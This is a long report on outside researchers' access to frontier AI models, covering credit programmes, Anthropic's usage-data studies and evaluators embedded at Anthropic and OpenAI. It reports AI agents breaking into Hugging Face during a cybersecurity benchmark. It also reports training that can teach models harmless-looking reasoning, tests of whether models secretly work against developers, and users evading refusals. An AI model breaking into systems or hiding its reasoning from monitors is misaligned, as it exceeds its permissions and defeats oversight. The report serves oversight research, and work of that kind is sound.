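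Testing each restriction on every product would have caught the later gaps. Three products, two types of account and two countries make 12 combinations. Ten prompts for each would make 120 prompts, not many more than the 98 Reuters used. xAI could have rerun this set after every change and seen on 14 January that its new rule did not cover the app.

Testing could not show whether xAI wanted Grok to refuse sexualised images of adults. The company had launched a "Spicy" mode in August 2025 to produce sexual content, and Musk's post helped to popularise the bikini pictures. X's head of product reported record engagement over four days in early January, though he didn't mention the images. Vergnolle believes the company removed safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Her reading of its motives fits the long gap between the public warning in May 2025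 and the first restrictions. A better test report would probably have made little difference to managers who saw sexualised images of adults as a selling point.

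## Researcher access programmes and the long-term study of risk

Nine Reuters reporters with ordinary accounts showed in two weeks that Grok still made sexualised images of real people. It is much harder to find out whether a model becomes safer over a year, or how often its users come to harm. That takes money, a model that stays the same between tests, and data that only the developer holds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run programmes for outside researchers, but their open programmes mainly provide small grants, typically $1,000 of credit for models already on sale to the public.

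### What the credit programmes offer

Researchers who send thousands of prompts use an API, or programming interface, and pay for each request. The programme terms below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
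| Who may apply | People at universities and research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Academics, including PhD students |
| Support | Up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year | $1,000 of credit, more in rare cases | Credit of no stated amount |
| Models | Any public model | Standard models only | Gemini models |
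| Review of applications | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Publication | Allowed, but researchers should report security problems at once | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| Normal usage policy | Applies | Applies | No exemption stated |

According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that keeps copies of developers' documentation, Google also lets recipients send more requests in a given time. Its programme covers robotics, rare diseases and materials science as well as safety tests, so studying risk is only part of its purpose.

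The usage policies cause the most trouble for anyone who wants to attack a model. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites proposals on how people could misuse the API and on new approaches to red teaming, yet recipients must follow the same usage policies as other customers. If OpenAI suspends a researcher by mistake, the researcher has to appeal through the help centre.

Anthropic is blunter. Its enforcement staff act whenever an organisation's rate of forbidden prompts passes a threshold, even if Anthropic paid for those prompts. People who study jailbreaks can accept the secrecy rules of its bug bounty instead, or get an exemption if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee who will request one. A critic with no friends at the company therefore has to choose between the risk of a ban and a secrecy agreement. (Proposals to protect such researchers come up later,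 under safe harbour.)

The credit programmes leave researchers freer to publish than the bounties do. Under OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, researchers may publish work on the API's weaknesses without asking first. OpenAI says only that it may act to protect users if a publication concerns security or misuse.

FAR.AI spent over $14,200 on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it looked for universal attacks, so the standard grant of $1,000 would have covered about 7% of the search on one model. OpenAI doesn't extend or renew its credits, so a three-year study needs at least three successful applications. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and doesn't explain its rejections. Neither company appears to publish how many applications it accepts.

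### Programmes with other purposes

Companies give far more free access to people who want to use a model than to people who want to study its dangers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a scheme that runs through 2027, includes the advanced GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and lets each recipient invite four colleagues. It is part of a $250 million initiative to support science, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026), and starts with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities. Recipients could study ChatGPT's failures, but a chat product is poorly suited to sending the same test prompt a thousand times.

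Google also offers cloud-computing credits for research in general, including up to $1,000 for PhD students. The *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require recipients to accept Google's usual licence.

Trusted access has a different purpose. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing get a more capable model than safety researchers with credit grants do, but they get it to find flaws in other software. Trusted access for biologists similarly lets professionals do work that the public filters would block.

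A few programmes give safety researchers access or support that customers lack. In December 2024 OpenAI invited applications to study its next models before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that participants build new tests or demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how a model could cause serious harm. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI said that the scheme would not replace its formal testing. Early access can reveal problems before launch, but not those that emerge over the following year. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people to do safety research for several months with guidance from its staff, though fellows may hesitate to criticise the company that pays and advises them.

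### Who chooses the questions

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) mapped the access that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection gave outsiders. The Mozilla Foundation supported the work, which drew on interviews with researchers. The paper's main criticism was that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or is less of a commercial threat.

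Anthropic picks the topics for its researcher access programme and may reject a proposal for any reason. It is entitled to have preferences about research it pays for, and it points out that anyone it rejects can buy credits like other customers. That is a fair answer for a project that costs a few hundred dollars, but it doesn't help someone who needs records of how people use the product or a model without filters, because Anthropic sells neither.

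Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to run a structured access programme, which they thought would probably require legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model, since it lets researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft under the Act for data on how the public used its Copilot assistant.

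EU law defines a research organisation as one whose main goal is research or teaching, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this definition can exclude groups that also campaign. Much of the evidence on Grok's images came from such groups. OpenAI's eligibility rules are looser and admit nonprofits that do research, but Google's programme accepts only academics.

### What a long study needs

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find the minimum access that each kind of safety research requires. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get access to a suitable model. Others could show that a model behaved in a certain way but couldn't explain why, because the developer hadn't disclosed how it trained the model.

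They also found that many evaluations only require sending prompts and reading answers, so a credit grant is enough for much useful work. It is insufficient mainly when a study has to measure small changes, examine the model's behaviour without its filters, or continue after a new model is released.

| Need | What it makes possible | In the credit programmes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version | Repeating a test months later on an unchanged model | No promise |
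| Notice before retirement | Running the old and new models side by side | No promise |
| Output probabilities | Detecting a small change in what a model tends to do | No promise |
| Fine-tuning, or further training | Checking whether a customer could train a safeguard away | Anthropic excludes it; the others make no promise |
| A version without filters | Telling whether the model or a filter stopped a request | Anthropic and OpenAI offer public models only; Google makes no promise |
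| Funds | Running enough tests for long enough | Usually $1,000 |

Output probabilities need some explanation. A language model gives every token that could come next a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If z is the score and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp( z(i) / T ) / Σ over all tokens j of exp( z(j) / T )

The software then picks one token according to these probabilities, and an ordinary user sees only the pick. Suppose that an update raises the chance that a model starts to comply with a dangerous request from 0.01% to 1%. Someone who can only read answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the new version comply in 100 tries. With access to the probabilities, the same person could spot the hundredfold rise with one query to each version, if the first word or two show whether the model will comply.

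Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that would give trusted researchers access to output probabilities, stable model versions, fine-tuning and more information about each model. They also ask for access to families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Researchers could then compare a model before and after safety training to measure what the training achieved.

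Developers have reasons to refuse some of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A tester with an unguarded model could misuse it, and a leak about a classifier's weak points would help attackers. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who did what, and on-site reading rooms.

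They propose three levels of access, each of which combines access to the model with information about it:

- At AL1, testers send prompts and read the answers, and get minimal information. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as output probabilities, and get substantial information. This might suit a model with much greater abilities than the last.
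- At AL3, they can examine the internals fully and fine-tune the model, and get comprehensive information. This might suit a step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the test results.

The levels give companies and testers a common vocabulary, which helps when a company says only that it gave outsiders "access". But Charnock and colleagues wrote mainly about tests before release. Even at AL1, the lowest level, testers may query a model trained without refusals or switch off its classifiers, so people who receive ordinary credits have less access than AL1 provides.

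The scheme is also poorly suited to long studies. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access, and their longest category is anything over 20 business days. That is longer than the week or less that Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a study of how risk develops could take years. Charnock and colleagues do note that other researchers can replicate a result only if the tested version remains available after newer ones replace it.

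Fine-tuning shows how coarse three levels of access can be. Bucknall and Trager consider basic fine-tuning part of the minimum for a research API, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it in their highest category, along with full inspection of a model's internals. A developer can let someone fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights, so the risk of theft is much lower than if it shared them.

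### When the model changes during the study

The best-known dispute about a changing model began in July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When asked whether certain numbers were prime, the March version was correct 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

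The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from other numbers. They argued that GPT-4 had largely switched its default answer, which is a change in behaviour and not a loss of ability. A programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code.

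Chen and colleagues later repeated the number test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level, so the choice of numbers did not fully explain the drop. They attributed part of it to the June version following an instruction to reason step by step less often. In that case, GPT-4 may have kept the ability, but people who reused their old prompts still got worse answers.

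The distinction also matters for safety. If a model refuses fewer dangerous requests after an update, users face a greater risk whether or not its underlying abilities have changed. But the developer needs to know whether they have, because a new instruction or a little more training may be enough to correct a change in behaviour alone.

Critics could rerun the test and change one thing at a time because OpenAI kept both versions available under dated names. If it had deleted the March version in June, nobody could have settled these questions. Later that July, OpenAI extended the March version's availability, citing feedback from customers and developers.

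A fixed model is not enough for long-term study if the developer keeps changing the filters and system instructions around it. In 2026, Anthropic added a new cyber classifier to Claude Fable 5 in July and narrowed its biology filter in August, without changing the model's name. A researcher who sent the same biology questions in June and late August would have seen far fewer of them go to a weaker model the second time, and could easily have concluded that Fable 5 itself had changed. Harrington and Vermeulen complained in 2024 that most developers were not open enough about such components. Researchers need a dated record of changes to filters and system instructions as well as to models. They also have to keep testing the current product, since that is what the public uses.

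Developers eventually withdraw old models. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its code-writing Codex models within days. Researchers protested because this would stop others from repeating published experiments that had used Codex, and OpenAI then kept the models available to people it approved through its Researcher Access Program. That exception was sensible, but researchers can't rely on it for other withdrawn models, since the programme's credits now apply only to public models. Anthropic accepts requests for certain retired models "in special cases", at the normal price and separately from its credit programme.

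### Anthropic Insights: questions without conversations

Access to a model, however good, doesn't show outsiders what millions of people do with the product. In 2024 none of the developers that Harrington and Vermeulen examined shared information about usage trends. Researchers often used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it contains an unusual amount of casual and creative writing.

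Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published in August 2026, describes a different arrangement. The company let three outside teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, investigate their own questions using its usage data. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

The tool is called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as whether Claude pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for each conversation in a sample. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open questions. Claude then writes a description of each group. The outside teams received only these descriptions, counts and percentages, not the conversations. Each team had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April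 and May. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from the programming tool Claude Code.

#### What the teams found

In the Stanford study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks into four tiers by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations they could assess, 44% were "consequential" and another 12% were "high-stakes". Legal and financial questions had the largest share of high-stakes work, at about 24%.

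Consequential and high-stakes work made up roughly 37% of Claude conversations. Anthropic's summary says over half, which is too high because it leaves out the 34% or so of conversations that contained no task to assess. Even at the lower figure, many people rely on a chatbot for contracts, regulatory filings and decisions about money.

Users directed the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. They ran into an obstacle in about half of them, often because a vague request led Claude to misread what they wanted. High-stakes conversations were the longest, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Safety tests that use one prompt and one response are therefore least like the high-stakes conversations.

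When Anthropic published its account, the other two teams had only early results. The Oxford team found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed and were more positive when Claude was warm. These are correlations, so Claude's warmth may have followed the user's mood instead of causing it.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It compares the time users spent on tasks with Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. METR compared data from before and after the release of a new Claude model, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time. This method relies on Claude to assess its own usefulness, but METR checked the estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

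#### How independent the studies were

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the contracts with the research teams. Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams were otherwise free to publish, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections, which it says concerned descriptions of how the tool works. It also released the data the teams had received, so others can check their calculations.

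Those are good terms for a voluntary programme, and much better than the secrecy agreements for the bounties. But Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. It removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results. That may well have been right, but Oxford could not read the conversations and judge for itself.

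#### What aggregates can't show

Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first a Claude model agreed with human labels 56% of the time, and they reworded the questions until it agreed on all of them. Even on fresh examples, ten correct answers out of ten would be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%, and these were the same examples they had used to improve the wording. They also ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to check whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Sampling error for the 56% figure is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, so mistakes by Claude are a much greater worry.

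Anthropic admits that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Its own staff would reword such a question many times over several weeks to fix this, but the outside teams couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for each new wording.

A correct percentage can be hard to interpret without the conversations behind it. In high-stakes work, people reworked Claude's answers less often than in consequential work (52% compared with 60%) and asked for explanations more often. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as closer scrutiny, but warn in their conclusion that it might weaken human oversight. Reading 50 of the conversations might have shown which interpretation was right.

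The method is weakest on deliberate misuse. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described people breaking its rules, but edited or withheld those that described how people got around its safeguards. In Stanford's case, the edited or withheld groups covered 4.28% of conversations, or about 11,000. Shao and colleagues could trace trouble in a conversation to a user's hostile intent in only about 750 cases. They describe a group of users who tried to get past refusals by claiming urgency or authority, but nobody can tell from the released data how common jailbreaks are or how often they work.

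Claude's descriptions are also an unreliable measure of harm. Anthropic had instructed it to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and found that it tends to favour the most harmful interpretation. For example, it might label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the size of such a group to measure how often a harm occurs.

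Privacy also limits the study of rare dangers because the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic responded that it would raise the minimum group size substantially. That should protect people better, but it will also hide more unusual behaviour, which can matter more than common behaviour if, for example, ten people are trying to make a weapon.

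Stanford's data from the pilot covered only 25 April to 9 May 2026. Each team had a separate sample, and the tool did not follow the same users over time, so the pilot was not a long-term study. The pilot also left out business customers and developers who use the API, who may face different risks. Anthropic could make the data much more useful by running the same multiple-choice questions every few months on a fresh sample. It would need to use the same version of Claude as the judge, because a different version could change the results even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

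### Whether the findings changed a product

None of the three companies appears to have published an example of a safeguard that it changed because of work under its credit programme. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google's programme page features a researcher who tested whether pop-up windows could distract Gemini while it operated a computer. Google doesn't say whether it altered Gemini as a result. Anthropic passes its aggregated data on rule-breaking to its safeguards team, but mentions no change to Claude in its August account. The only concrete change it reports is to Insights itself, where the privacy audit led to the plan for larger groups.

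Some findings may have led to fixes that nobody announced. A grant recipient might report a flaw privately, or a company's staff might retrain a filter after reading a paper. Outsiders can't tell whether a company made such a fix or ignored the work. OpenAI and Anthropic could make this clearer by publishing a list of the projects they fund and, a year later, what they did in response to each one.

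The paid attacks and government tests have a much clearer record, partly because of how they work. Britain's AI Security Institute could attack OpenAI's biology safeguards again after each repair, whereas a researcher who receives credits has no regular contact with the people who could fix a problem. Much of the research also concerns broad tendencies that a patch can't fix, such as people relying on Claude for legal decisions.

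Researchers' best-documented influence has been on how long models stay available, as with Codex.

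## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A researcher with API credits can test a released model, but can't see how the company trained it, what went wrong when staff used it or what those staff worry about. Evaluators working inside the company can see some of this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR access close to an employee's. OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations a month later. Both arrangements are voluntary, and each company chose its own evaluators.

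### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, Reuters reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who study alignment risks, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article that relays a TechCrunch report. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

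Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News describes them as things Anthropic may cut from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who has read a document can say whether it changes the conclusion, even if the document stays secret.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. That should discourage Anthropic from cutting a passage just because it is embarrassing, although readers would still have to decide which side to believe.

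Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish everything. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic lets outsiders study it and report their conclusions. The company compares this to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, although a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

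METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None announced |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to Tier 2 | METR |

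SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. A trial period makes sense for access to dangerous information, but it is harder to justify for publication, because an evaluator hoping for better terms has a reason to write a mild report.

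In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, which covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic has not said which tier Faculty belongs to. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before, so Faculty will probably start with the publication rights of Tier 1.

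### What prompting a released model can't reveal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If the agents compromised systems in 1% of internal runs, an outsider testing them with ChatGPT's setup would see it less than once in 10,000 runs, and could reasonably conclude that it never happened.

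METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the break-in at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps.

METR proposes that investigators of such incidents read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Transcripts record what an agent did, and training records may show whether it will do the same thing elsewhere. If a company has rewarded a model for getting high scores by any available means, a break-in during a test is less likely to be a one-off.

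Anthropic's August risk report contains several facts of this kind. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz lists a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and training in which grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. A tester who later reads that reasoning may find it reassuring, and cannot learn how Anthropic graded it by prompting the model.

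A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which led it to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's own staff had missed the gap despite having far more access than any outside evaluator. Access gives evaluators a chance to find such problems, but they also need to know where to look.

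### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments for a year before it got desks in the company's offices. A risk report sets out a claim about how dangerous a company's models are and the evidence for it, and METR checks whether the evidence is good enough.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first such report, concluded that its models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) lists the kinds of evidence behind this conclusion, including capability tests, an audit of the models' alignment, information about safeguards and the observed behaviour of models already in use. Outsiders can collect some of this evidence by prompting the models, but the company has much more of it.

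The next review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Anthropic revised the report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions, publishing the two reviews with an account of how they differed. METR also said it would publish another review if changes in Anthropic's final public version materially affected its opinions. This is a useful safeguard because a company could otherwise alter its report after getting a good review.

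METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research and development. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

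Small samples are a serious problem when a company wants to rule something out. If 20 employees all say a model can't do their job, up to about 15% of their colleagues could still disagree, according to the 3/n rule from Anthropic's bounties.

METR reached this verdict in the updated review, which already took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the revisions did not settle the dispute. METR's objection to Anthropic's argument gave readers less reason to believe the company's rating, but it doesn't prove that the risk was high.

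The February claim was also out of date by the time METR published its reviews on 8 May. The reviews covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already given to selected partners. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The models had improved in the meantime, so the higher ratings are not evidence that METR's criticism changed Anthropic's mind. METR published its review of the August misalignment section on 20 October and of the research section on 5 November, roughly ten and twelve weeks after the report. A team working inside the company all year could in principle raise its objections before the company relies on a bad argument.

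In a separate project, Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers believed that AI was responsible for much of the increase, though they disagreed on some points. The evidence included scores for unreleased models, so nobody could have measured this by prompting a released one.

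Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they were extensive and made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. Not helping competitors speed up is a plausible safety reason, but it also suits Anthropic's business. Readers who can't see the details have to trust METR's judgement of what they mean.

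### Who controls what evaluators publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

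The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems reasonable for individuals, but it would be more of a problem for whole organisations because few could do the work.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and chose what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.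 If the company decides what counts as confidential, that clause can give it something close to a veto over publication.

A company can also influence a report without cutting anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they admitted that how they drafted, edited and redacted the report depended partly on the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission, which they deserve credit for publishing, is good evidence for her view.

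On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's published terms meet at least part of this proposal, because they allow METR to discuss redactions openly.

### Money and commercial ties

In September, evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide describes what appears to be the same letter as arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

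Accenture would fail that test because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluation work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable partnership.

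METR is in a better position because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AI companies give it free access and model usage, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering. METR has no fee to lose after a critical report, but it could still lose access, and it couldn't do its job if every developer refused to admit it.

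### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them access like an employee's. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

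| Assessor | What it examines | A known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results about internal-only models stay private |
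| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has the clearest plan. Six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Someone outside OpenAI could attempt only the red teaming, because testing the other claims requires training data, records of internal use or the model's full reasoning. Even limited inside access is therefore valuable.

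Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of damaging information from employees that Apollo can't establish independently.

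Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the outside teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it has been given, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

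Mowshowitz approves of the work but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that the assessors cannot see the company's Slack messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover the company's practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. This suggests that the programme is a first step, though OpenAI has no obligation to continue it.

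None of the four appears to have published findings from these assessments by early December 2026, less than three weeks after the announcement. Apollo's four months would run until about mid-March.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI said on 1 October that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mowshowitz writes that they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

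In an open letter, the three dismissed safety researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied on 9 October that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

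Balesni later said that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. All three see the November programme as a retreat from that promise. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

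Whichever side is right about the dismissals, employees who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside organisation may avoid giving frank answers to the next evaluator, even when the rules allow it. OpenAI could make this less likely by telling staff exactly what they may share with each evaluator.

### Can six people examine a whole laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that METR's team would spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and would miss the problems in whatever it didn't reach. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

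A rough calculation supports him. Suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen records of a model's behaviour a day for 20 working days, or 6,000 records. They would have a better than 99% chance of seeing a problem that appears in one record in 1,000, but only about a 6% chance of seeing one that appears in one record in 100,000. Evaluators can improve these odds by following tips from staff and looking where trouble is likely, which is one reason private interviews are so useful.

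Outside evaluators can also have AI systems read material for them. The researchers on the Hugging Face case had to do this for much of their analysis because there was too much material. They warned that the AI agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and were much less reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the team, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The method lets a small team search far more material, but it makes a finding of "nothing suspicious" less reliable.

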